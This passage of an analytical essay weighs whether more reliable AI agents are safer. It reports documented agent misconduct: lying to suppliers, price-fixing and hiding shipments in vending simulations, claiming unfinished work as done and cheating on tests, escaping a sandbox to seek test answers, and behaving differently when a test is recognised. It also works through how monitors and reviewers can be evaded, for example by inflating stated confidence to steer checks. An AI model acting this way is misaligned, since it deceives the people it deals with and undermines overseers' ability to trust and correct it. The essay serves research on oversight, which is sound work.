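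While agents are clumsy, that absence is fairly good evidence. Suppose three agents had tried the secret plan of 100 steps. If each step had a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that all three escaped notice would be 5%. At 0.1% it would be 74%, so the same clean record would be very weak evidence. In either case, a clean record gives no information about an agent that can tell it would probably fail and therefore doesn't try. Current models are often poor judges of their own chances, and reliability researchers are working to make them better.

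## How agents behave once they stop breaking down

According to premise 4, agents' goals do not improve at the same pace as their ability to achieve them. Well before today's agents existed, researchers had observed goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains skilled in a situation it never encountered in training but uses that skill to pursue the wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game where a character must get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Fetching the coin and reaching the end had always earned the same score, so training did not reward the agent for preferring the coin. Placing the coin at random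 in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but this fix depends on someone thinking to vary the coin's position.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when it is scored correctly. In an experiment that Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described the same year, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and it learned to do so by following an expert player. When the researchers swapped the expert for a player that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed this player just as closely and received repeated penalties.

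These agents were small networks that couldn't take instructions in words, and a modern agent told to fetch a coin would presumably fetch it. But the cause of the failure still applies. When two goals earn the same score in training, an agent can learn either one. If the CoinRun agent had been more reliable, it would only have reached the wall more often.

### The first vending-machine test

Agents now get their goals in writing, so one way to test premise 4 is to give them a long job and watch how they behave as they get better at it. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, had language models run a simulated vending machine.

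The agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It searched the web for wholesalers and ordered by email, and another model wrote the wholesalers' replies using information about the real businesses. A second agent played the person who fills the machine and collects the cash. A formula calculated each day's sales from prices, product range, season and weather. Each task is easy, but it was hard to keep doing them all for 2,000 messages while seeing only the last 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of the record, plus whatever the agent looked up in its notes.

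Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, reached $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with, and every model broke down in some runs. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent treated its orders as delivered when they hadn't arrived, and told its helper to stock the goods. It also misread the rule for going bankrupt. It wrote to an executive team that didn't exist, announced that the business was closed and, when it was still charged the daily fee, tried to contact the FBI.

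Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and the agent's memory filling up, so forgetting doesn't seem to explain them. Even in the runs that survived, all the models did much less per day after about 120 days.

An agent like this can't carry out any long plan. But Backlund and Petersson wrote that acquiring money and managing resources are "capabilities that have dual-use potential", because an AI would need them in many of the scenarios people fear. They warned that developers who trained for a high score on the test "may unintentionally advance the very capabilities we aim to assess". They published it anyway because they thought that without measurements, people would be unprepared when those capabilities arrived.

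### Agents that last the year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the next, harder version of the test. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, reliable ones go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Each agent runs for a simulated year unless it goes bankrupt, and its score is the money in its account at the end. The first version ended runs after 2,000 messages and included unsold stock in the score, so comparing its $2,218 with the scores that follow doesn't show progress.

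Steadiness is better evidence of progress, and the best agents now work at the same rate all year, with no sign of the old decline. They are still mediocre at running a shop, since a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to an Andon Labs estimate reported by the research group Epoch AI.

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018 in early 2026, and its conduct alarmed the testers. Their list, quoted in the business magazine Inc., includes price collusion and lying to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. Opus 4.7 averaged more, at $10,937, and also deceived others and formed cartels.

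The next model, Opus 4.8, broke this pattern. Its predecessors had stopped breaking down but had learned to cheat, which fitted the worry that reliability brings dangerous agents sooner. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that testers found none of the deception or power-seeking they had seen in those earlier models. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often, and it earned much less than Opus 4.7.

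Fable 5 followed in June, and Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that some of the misconduct came back. The model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had offered a lower price, and it planned to turn a rival into a dependent customer whose prices it could dictate. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap that wide in either direction would turn up by chance about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to collude. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but a larger share of them concerned coordination, so the extra email doesn't explain the whole difference.

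In July, Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in the solo test, a record at the time. In the competitive version, where several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other, it behaved worse than its rivals by most measures. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), it broke 11 truces, compared with two for OpenAI's model and one for Kimi. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six games, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. The counts of broken truces would be more informative with the number each model agreed to, because an agent that makes more truces has more to break.

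OpenAI's model also misbehaved in that test. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for no less than $2.15 and then charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

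Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published with the model, concludes that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". This does not rule out old ones, as the two preceding Opus models with high scores had already lied and fixed prices.

### Honest and dishonest winners

By September, enough models had been tested to compare conduct with earnings across companies. The table combines each model's solo score with the testers' accounts of its behavior in both versions of the benchmark, taken mostly from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

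| Agent | Average balance after a year | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it was never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes; proposed or joined cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about thirty times; lied to suppliers |
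| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Fixed prices; lied to suppliers and customers |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices; refused to join cartels |

The two best-behaved models rank first and last at running the business. An agent can evidently run it well without lying, and one that lies can still do worse than its predecessor. These results therefore don't support the claim that an agent that lasts the year must start cheating, or the claim that good conduct comes automatically with competence.

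Some of the apparent decline in honesty may come from how a lie is defined. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. An agent that quotes a wrong price because it has lost track of its invoices has made an error, but a better agent that quotes the same price with the invoice in view has lied. As agents get better at keeping records, more of their false statements will count as lies, even if the total number of false statements doesn't rise.

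But the September examples go well beyond this. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts for months. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the invented price. An agent needs orderly records and some arithmetic to lie this well, and the Sonnet agent that lost track of its deliveries could hardly have done it.

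Grok 4.7 went further and wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. Notes are a standard remedy for agents that lose track of their task. Here they also preserved misconduct that the agent would otherwise have had to come up with again each time. This is the clearest case in the vending tests of a reliability tool making misconduct more consistent.

### What the agents were told to do

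The instructions explain part of the behavior. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reports that Opus 4.6 was told to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. The prompt that Andon Labs publishes for the second version includes the phrase "judged solely on your bank account balance". A human manager with those orders would still know that fraud is illegal, but might reasonably conclude that nobody minded a bluff about a competitor's price. In the competitive games, management answered every complaint with the same automatic message and never intervened, so the agents also had evidence that conduct had no consequences.

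Still, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra played honestly in a test designed to reward only profit, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation. Differences between the models must account for the rest.

The lies, the cartels and the unpaid refunds were all ways of raising the balance, the goal the agents had been given, so they show coherence within a task. For premise 4 to lead to a takeover, agents would need aims that outlast the task, and a simulated business that ends after a year is a poor test for such aims. Opus 5's broken truces are, if anything, evidence against AIs cooperating with each other, though the scoring was individual and the rivals came from other companies. Fable 5's plan to control a competitor's supplies is more relevant, because the model planned to gain power over a rival as a way to make money, though nobody had asked it to gain power over anyone.

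Opus 4.8 is the best evidence that developers can change a model's conduct separately from its skill. It came out between two models that behaved worse, so technical progress alone can't explain its better conduct. Opus 5.5 suggests that developers can even change one behavior at a time, since it stopped colluding but still lied to suppliers.

Both of these models earned less than the Opus model before them, but Andon Labs found many causes for Opus 4.8's lower earnings that have little to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in a single run. It also accepted prices about twice as high, often left the machine mostly empty, and rewrote the same strategy document around a hundred times per run. The testers suspect that the model reasoned too long. At its highest setting it used about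 five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it more often ran out of room and had to replace its record of events with a summary. On a lower setting it did much better, though still not as well as Opus 4.7. Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 and lost to it in the competitive games, so dishonesty doesn't reliably increase earnings either.

An agent's conduct can also improve while its goals, which premise 4 is about, stay the same. When Opus 4.8 turned down a chance to cheat, its written reasoning was usually about possible punishment. It skipped one deal because collusion was "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts, but if Opus 4.8 held back for fear of punishment, its good conduct would last only as long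 as it expected to be punished for cheating.

### Work that looks finished

A vending simulation scores an agent on a number it can't fake, but much real work has no such number, and agents fail differently there. In an April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt described spending months giving Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 large, difficult projects to do on their own. The models often stopped early and said they had finished. They skipped the parts they were most likely to get wrong, and their final reports listed what they had done in a way that implied they had completed the whole project. On very hard tasks, they quite often cheated and didn't say so.

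Greenblatt also had other copies of the model review the work, which helped, but less than one would hope. Runs that cheated and exaggerated accomplished less but looked better, so a reviewer's opinion could have surprisingly little to do with real progress. Reviewers believed some write-ups even when they had explicit instructions to look for the kind of cheating that had taken place. Yet when Greenblatt asked a model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't.

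Greenblatt's impression was that AIs were improving faster at making work seem good than at doing good work, at least where the work is hard to check. This is close to a small-scale version of premise 4. The proposed explanation is that training rewards apparent success. If a grader can't distinguish a thorough job from a convincing summary of half a job, the summary earns the same score for less effort. As with the CoinRun agent, training then rewards two different goals equally.

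These observations come from one demanding user, who points out that pushing models to their limits makes such behavior more common, and that in many of the examples it's unclear whether the model was misaligned or just not capable enough. The observations also suggest that an agent's reliability can't be neatly separated from its goals. An agent that quits early and claims to be done is both unreliable and mildly misaligned, and training it to finish the job and report honestly would fix both problems.

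Greenblatt attributes the behavior to motivated reasoning and a jumble of learned habits that happened to score well, rather than to a coherent goal of the models' own. He still argues that stronger versions of this behavior could end in takeover if models learned to pursue apparent success over increasingly long periods and to tamper with whatever would later determine their score.

Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the specific problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that they would be almost gone. Companies lose money when an agent abandons a job halfway, so they have good reason to fix that. Greenblatt was much less hopeful about work on which even experts disagree, where customers can't easily tell that anything is wrong. If that forecast is right, commercial pressure will improve agents' behavior where people can see it, and agents will seem better behaved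 than they are.

### When a prohibition looks like a fault

Developers train agents to persist because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle is no use for long tasks. But prohibitions also block an agent's actions, so an agent that has learned to get around obstacles can treat a message that access is forbidden as another fault to work around.

Training could teach agents to work around prohibitions without anyone intending it. Suppose developers train an agent on 1,000 tasks in which something blocks the obvious route. In 950 of them the block is a fault, such as a server that doesn't respond. In the other 50 it is a prohibition, such as a folder the agent has no permission to open. The score depends only on whether the agent finishes. An agent that tries to get around every block finishes 80% of the tasks. An agent that respects prohibitions finishes 80% of the 950 and none of the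 50, which is 76% of the total, so training will favor the first agent.

Penalties deter agents from ignoring prohibitions only if developers catch enough of the violations. Suppose an agent that ignores a prohibition finishes its task 80% of the time and gets caught half the time. If it gains one point for finishing and loses one for getting caught, ignoring the prohibition earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 points on average, while stopping earns nothing. Stopping becomes the better choice if developers catch more than 80% of violations, or if they give the agent more than 0.3 points for stopping and reporting the block. Rewarding the agent for stopping seems better than increasing the penalty, which could also teach it to avoid getting caught. But an agent that earns too much for stopping will start to give up on faults it could have fixed.

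Real agents do go past such limits. Greenblatt mentions models that use access keys they shouldn't, delete files or cross security boundaries to complete a difficult task, and notes that Anthropic calls this "overeagerness". In the best-known case, in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model being tested for hacking ability escaped its isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of the test's answers. OpenAI described the model as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" (quoted in Schneier and Raghavan, *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*).

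The agent pursued its users' request further than they would have wanted, and no hidden motive is needed to explain that. A less persistent model would have failed the test and stopped there, so in this case the persistence that makes an agent useful on long jobs also caused the damage. This is the strongest support in this section for the view that reliability and good conduct can conflict.

More reliable agents don't have to misbehave, though. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a hard or even impossible task and checks whether it oversteps the limits set for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra is also the stronger model, and it topped the vending test without lying. Because OpenAI built the test around a failure it already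 knew about, the result mainly shows that developers can correct a specific, known fault in conduct without making the model worse at its work.

Agents seem to have improved most where developers can state what they want and measure whether they got it. The Princeton group found that recent models break far fewer rules on an airline's service desk, where the rules are in writing and a checker looks for violations. The vending agents had no written rule against inventing a quote. Schneier and Raghavan observe that dozens of benchmarks measure how well AI writes code or passes exams, but no benchmark measures whether it did what the user meant. They expect agents to improve at this once such a benchmark exists, as agents already have at resisting instructions that attackers hide in the text they read.

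### Agents that recognise a test

Any such measure will have to account for models detecting that they are being tested. In the vending simulations, models often used this awareness as an excuse. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". It also reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. If a model lies only to people it has identified as simulated, its lies are weak evidence of how it would treat real people.

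Fable 5 did refuse to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that what the model was willing to do depended less on how harmful an act was than on how easily someone could detect it.

By November, awareness of being tested had become strong enough to spoil the test. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation and remembered details from the paper about it, such as the formula for customer demand. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It also traded timidly, with orders too small to earn wholesale prices, and came twelfth. Its suspicions were reasonable, since the public description of the test warns of dishonest suppliers and bankruptcies. But they make its score weak evidence of how well it would run a business it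 believed to be real, and would make good conduct weak evidence of its honesty.

A quick experiment on the same model suggests how much this can matter. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used tasks that offer an obvious way to cheat. On one of them, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line had almost no effect on Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

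On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, a third as often as the next most honest model, Opus 5.5. When peralice read the transcripts more closely, it turned out that in some of the remaining cases the model had lied about the numbers in its own code, which weakened the early impression that Anthropic might have solved the problem. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls all of it very tentative. As a control, peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with unintended flaws, and the model exploited them.

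## Whether reliable agents are easier to oversee

Fable 5.2's ability to recognise a test is a problem for the view that reliable agents are easier to predict and oversee, because that view depends on what people can learn by testing agents and checking their work. The best case for the view is that consistent behavior lets people predict from tests how an agent will act in use, a calibrated agent's confidence helps people decide when to check its work, fewer accidents make deliberate misconduct easier to notice, and systems that people can restore and control limit damage whatever caused it.

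### Tests as a guide to use

If an agent deletes a customer's file every time it meets a certain kind of request, a tester who tries that request once will see the deletion. If it deletes the file only one time in ten, the tester needs 29 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. Consistent agents therefore take fewer tries to test, and a clean result is better evidence about them.

Tests can predict real misbehavior fairly well even for models that aren't perfectly consistent. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies fell into 20 categories of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After each release, they compared these predicted rates with the actual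 ones. The two were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking. The simulation put its rate at 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. On average, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they were usually better when a rate had changed a lot. The forecasts were for single replies in a chat. Long agent tasks are harder to simulate because the files and websites they depend on keep changing.

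Even a perfectly realistic test can miss rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a model in use often receives orders of magnitude more requests than testers can send. After 1,000 test runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses.

A more serious problem is that an agent can behave one way in every test and another way in use. Repeating the test wouldn't reveal this, and the agent would score perfectly for consistency. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, compared with 89% for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, and 50% for guessing. The newest model in each company's family did best.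 The experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which the effect of suspecting a test on safety-relevant behavior varied in both size and direction from model to model. In other experiments, cited in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and removing that reasoning could increase such actions. Testers can look for remarks about being tested, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model that makes none may still have noticed. OpenAI's method helps because it uses real conversations, and OpenAI's models showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as they do in real use.

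A deceptive agent that rarely slips can also keep a clean record, in tests as well as in real use, so that record is weaker evidence that the agent is safe. Greater reliability makes test results more informative only if the agent isn't hiding anything.

### Confidence as a guide to checking

Suppose an agent has failed 10 of its 100 tasks and a reviewer has time to check only 20. If the agent's stated confidence is lower on every failed task than on any successful one, checking the 20 tasks with the lowest confidence will find all 10 failures. If its confidence is unrelated to success, the reviewer will find two on average. Finding more failures this way depends on discrimination, which is how well the agent's confidence separates failures from successes. The Princeton group found that discrimination had not improved on open-ended tasks.

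An agent can also stop and ask a person to decide. Pan and colleagues count this as reliable behavior when the agent notices that its reasoning is incomplete. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, 35% of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and only 11% were to get approval before acting.

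But an agent's confidence reflects whether it expects to succeed at the task, not whether it is honest about its methods. An agent that intends to pass a software test by cheating can truthfully report 95% confidence that it will pass. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy by pressuring models to contradict beliefs they state elsewhere. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate, but they still told deliberate falsehoods under pressure. Those models are old by now, but in the vending tests of 2026, success in business was similarly not associated with honesty.

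An agent that has sabotaged a task could use its stated confidence to steer the reviewer away from it. If the reviewer always checks the 20 tasks with the lowest confidence, the agent only has to report high confidence on the sabotaged one. The reviewer could instead choose 15 tasks by confidence and five at random from the other 85. With perfect discrimination, this would still find all ten ordinary failures. It would have only a 6% chance of finding the sabotage, but the agent couldn't lower that chance by lying about its confidence.

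### Accidents as cover for misconduct

AI companies already use AI models, called monitors, to read transcripts of what their agents have done and flag anything suspicious. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how people then examine the flagged activity and decide how to respond. Accidents that get flagged take up these people's time.

If an agent commits 100 harmful acts by accident and one on purpose over 10,000 runs, and a monitor flags all 101 and nothing else, about 1% of the flagged acts are deliberate. Investigators who can recognise a deliberate act, but can examine only 20 cases chosen at random, have about a 20% chance of finding it (20/101). If developers then make the agent more careful, so that accidents fall from 100 to five but the deliberate act remains, one of the six flagged acts (17%) is deliberate. The investigators can examine all six,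 so they will find it.

This is probably the best argument that reliability work helps against misaligned agents as well as clumsy ones. But it assumes that the monitor still notices the deliberate act, and an agent that makes fewer mistakes at work may also make fewer when it hides what it has done. Reliability work gradually removes the reassurance that Anthropic drew from its model's weakness at this in its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025). The report argued that the evidence on Claude Opus 4 gave strong reassurance about harms that would require "extended, high-reliability execution and evasion of detection", and less about others.

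The table adds two complications to the example, one at a time.

| | 100 accidents | 5 accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that investigators reach the deliberate act | 20% | 100% |
| The same, if the act escapes flagging half the time | 10% | 50% |
| The same, if the monitor always flags the act but also flags 100 harmless ones | 10% | 19% |

If the monitor misses the deliberate act half the time, both chances halve, so investigators are still five times as likely to reach it when there are few accidents. If only the careful agent learns to hide, the comparison is less favorable, but investigators still do better with that agent as long as the monitor flags its deliberate act more than about a fifth of the time. When the monitor misses the act half the time, though, reducing accidents further can't raise their chance past 50%. With five accidents, they would have 14 or 15 examinations left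 for nearly 10,000 unflagged runs, which gives them little more than a 0.1% chance of finding the act there.

False alarms weaken the argument more. If the monitor also flags 100 harmless acts, investigators spend most of their time on those, and eliminating nearly all the accidents only doubles their chance of reaching the deliberate act. So the benefit of a more reliable agent depends heavily on how good the monitor is, which outsiders know little about. Companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do, but GovAI considers their reporting of the results insufficient.

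A monitor also needs records to read. Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* gives the example of a bank whose agents verify customers' identities and credit histories. Storing every reasoning step, tool call and message between agents would be impractically expensive, and several organisations would hold parts of the record without sharing them.

### Damage that people can undo

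Pan and colleagues add two dimensions to the Princeton group's four. Recoverability is whether people can detect a failure, stop it, and reverse or contain its effects, and how long this takes. Governability is whether people can audit and constrain a system's decisions over time. A backup restores a deleted database whether the agent deleted it by mistake or on purpose, so of the four claims, this one depends least on knowing the agent's goals.

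Being able to undo an agent's actions also takes some pressure off the people who approve them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, suggests checkpoints and rollback so that developers can undo unwanted effects instead of catching every problem beforehand. Most agent actions seem to be reversible. Anthropic had Claude classify about a million actions that agents took through its public interface, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. That is still around 8,000 actions, and Claude judged each action without seeing the rest of the task.

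Controls of this kind work only if the agent can't change them. Pan and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's authority as they would an untrusted account's, and using a separate mechanism that the agent can't alter to check every action with outside effects. Lemkin recovered the deleted data even though the agent insisted that no rollback was possible, because the rollback didn't depend on the agent being right. If an agent could delete the backups, edit the logs or grant itself new permissions, its users would have much less protection. Users also have to notice the damage in time, since a backup kept for 30 days can't reverse a change discovered after 60.

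One control of this kind came into wide use in 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Within Anthropic, it stopped an agent whose queued deletions would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. It also stopped an agent that tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive, and another that tried to take on a role with full administrative control when it needed only read access to billing data.

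Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks designed to get past the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. For some harms, blocking is the only protection, because nobody can make a leaked password secret again.

### Why people check dependable machines less

All this assumes that the people overseeing agents keep paying attention. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the classic account of why they may not, the psychologist Bainbridge wrote about factories and aircraft. Experiments on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators also stop monitoring equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

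Someone who only watches a process also gradually forgets how to run it, yet is expected to take over when something unusual goes wrong. The machine may make decisions faster and from more information than its supervisor can follow. A good control system can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and thought the most successful ones, which seldom need anyone to step in, might require the most investment in training people.

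Checking reliable agents less can be sensible. If one action in 100 is bad, a reviewer who spends a minute on each action will find a bad one every 100 minutes on average. If only one in 10,000 is bad, finding it takes about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. Few employers would pay for that unless they thought the rare bad action might be far worse than an ordinary bad action.

Later research has mostly supported Bainbridge. People pay less attention to whatever a machine is handling, according to work summarised in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026). *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes experiments in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) notes that as automation becomes more robust, people become less aware of their situation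 and less likely to take over when they need to.

This could undo the gain in the example of the flagged acts. Suppose accidents fall from 100 to five, and the company responds by having its investigators examine only one case instead of 20. Their chance of examining the deliberate act is then one in six, or 17%, slightly lower than with the clumsy agent.

### How people supervise agents now

The best data on ordinary use come from Anthropic, and they are mixed. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving every step to watching for trouble, which is plausible. Fewer approvals need not mean less oversight, since earlier research cited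 in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that developers oversee agents by setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result.

People also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. According to The Decoder's summary, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. These figures don't measure how many errors the staff missed.

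That requires experiments in which the researchers know where the errors are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write short programs with a coding agent. On some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the available checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects, and in 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the program at four or five out of five. Experience with AI agents made no difference, although programming skill did.

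A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. When a silent defect came straight after a task the agent had obviously failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed it in one of 11. These numbers are small, but they are what we would expect from Bainbridge's account. They suggest that users of a more reliable agent will have fewer reminders to look closely, because they will see it fail less often. More encouragingly, the success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier programs turned out.

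People do worse when they approve actions one by one. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with a coding agent and replaced one of its permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for a product change, and the testers had less to lose than they would have had on their own projects. But its figures from real use also suggest inattention, since users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of whole plans.

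Some users turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, and in 80 of them the user had set the agent to act without asking. The alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session, many of which showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

Reliable agents can reduce this kind of fatigue, an advantage that Bainbridge's argument leaves out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that an agent that asks for approval hundreds of times can be less safe than one that asks five times, because the reviewer ends up approving everything. An agent that needs less correction can ask less often, so people can give each request more attention. Whether that outweighs complacency probably depends on what the agent asks about. Having people review a few plans and high-risk actions seems much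 better than having them watch a long run of routine steps.

### What erratic agents cost

Even if unreliability gives some protection against a takeover, it also causes accidents. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can threaten the systems it works on without any attacker or bad goal. An airline's agent that grants only three of five identical refund requests isn't enforcing any policy. When agents use one another's output, all the later work can depend on a single wrong answer.

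In March 2026 the researchers at Princeton University wrote that no agent was close to reliable enough to work alone in critical systems, where the stakes are higher. Companies may use agents there anyway. If they do, keeping the agents erratic would certainly cause accidents and might not hinder a takeover. METR's tests suggest that erratic execution was not the main obstacle to a takeover for models in early 2026.

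Erratic agents could do the most lasting harm in safety research. Suppose a laboratory has its agents evaluate 100 proposed methods for keeping AI under control, of which only ten work. The agents approve nine of those ten, but also 20% of the useless ones, or 18. Two thirds of the approved methods are then useless. If the agents approved only 2% of the useless methods, that share would fall to about a sixth. People usually notice that ordinary software doesn't work when they use it, but a laboratory might discover that a safety method was useless only after relying on it to control a stronger model. This danger led Demski to propose work against slop.

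However, making research agents more consistent would solve only part of this problem. Contradictory results from two runs show that something is wrong, but rerunning an agent won't expose a mistake it makes every time. Automatic tests don't solve this, because *AI agents and painted facades* concludes that their results can be anything from noisy to deceiving. Greenblatt had the same trouble with reviewers who believed exaggerated reports. Research agents mainly need to judge evidence correctly and admit what they haven't done, and repeated runs are a weak test of either.

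The argument for reliability is simpler for monitors than for agents. An erratic monitor misses misconduct at random and wastes investigators' time on false alarms, so making monitors more reliable directly improves oversight. However, a method for training better monitors may also train better agents.

### What carries over from aviation

People who want dependable AI often point to aviation, where, as Rabanser and colleagues note, US regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Testing alone could not demonstrate that rate, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without such an error, or more than 300,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers therefore also rely on their understanding of how each part works, how it fails and what conditions it will meet.

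Pan and colleagues adapt this approach to AI. They say a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence that applies to the exact system in use. Changing the model, its instructions or its tools may invalidate that evidence. To show by testing alone that an agent is 99.999% reliable, a company would need it to complete about 300,000 tasks without a failure, and might have to repeat the tests after the next update.

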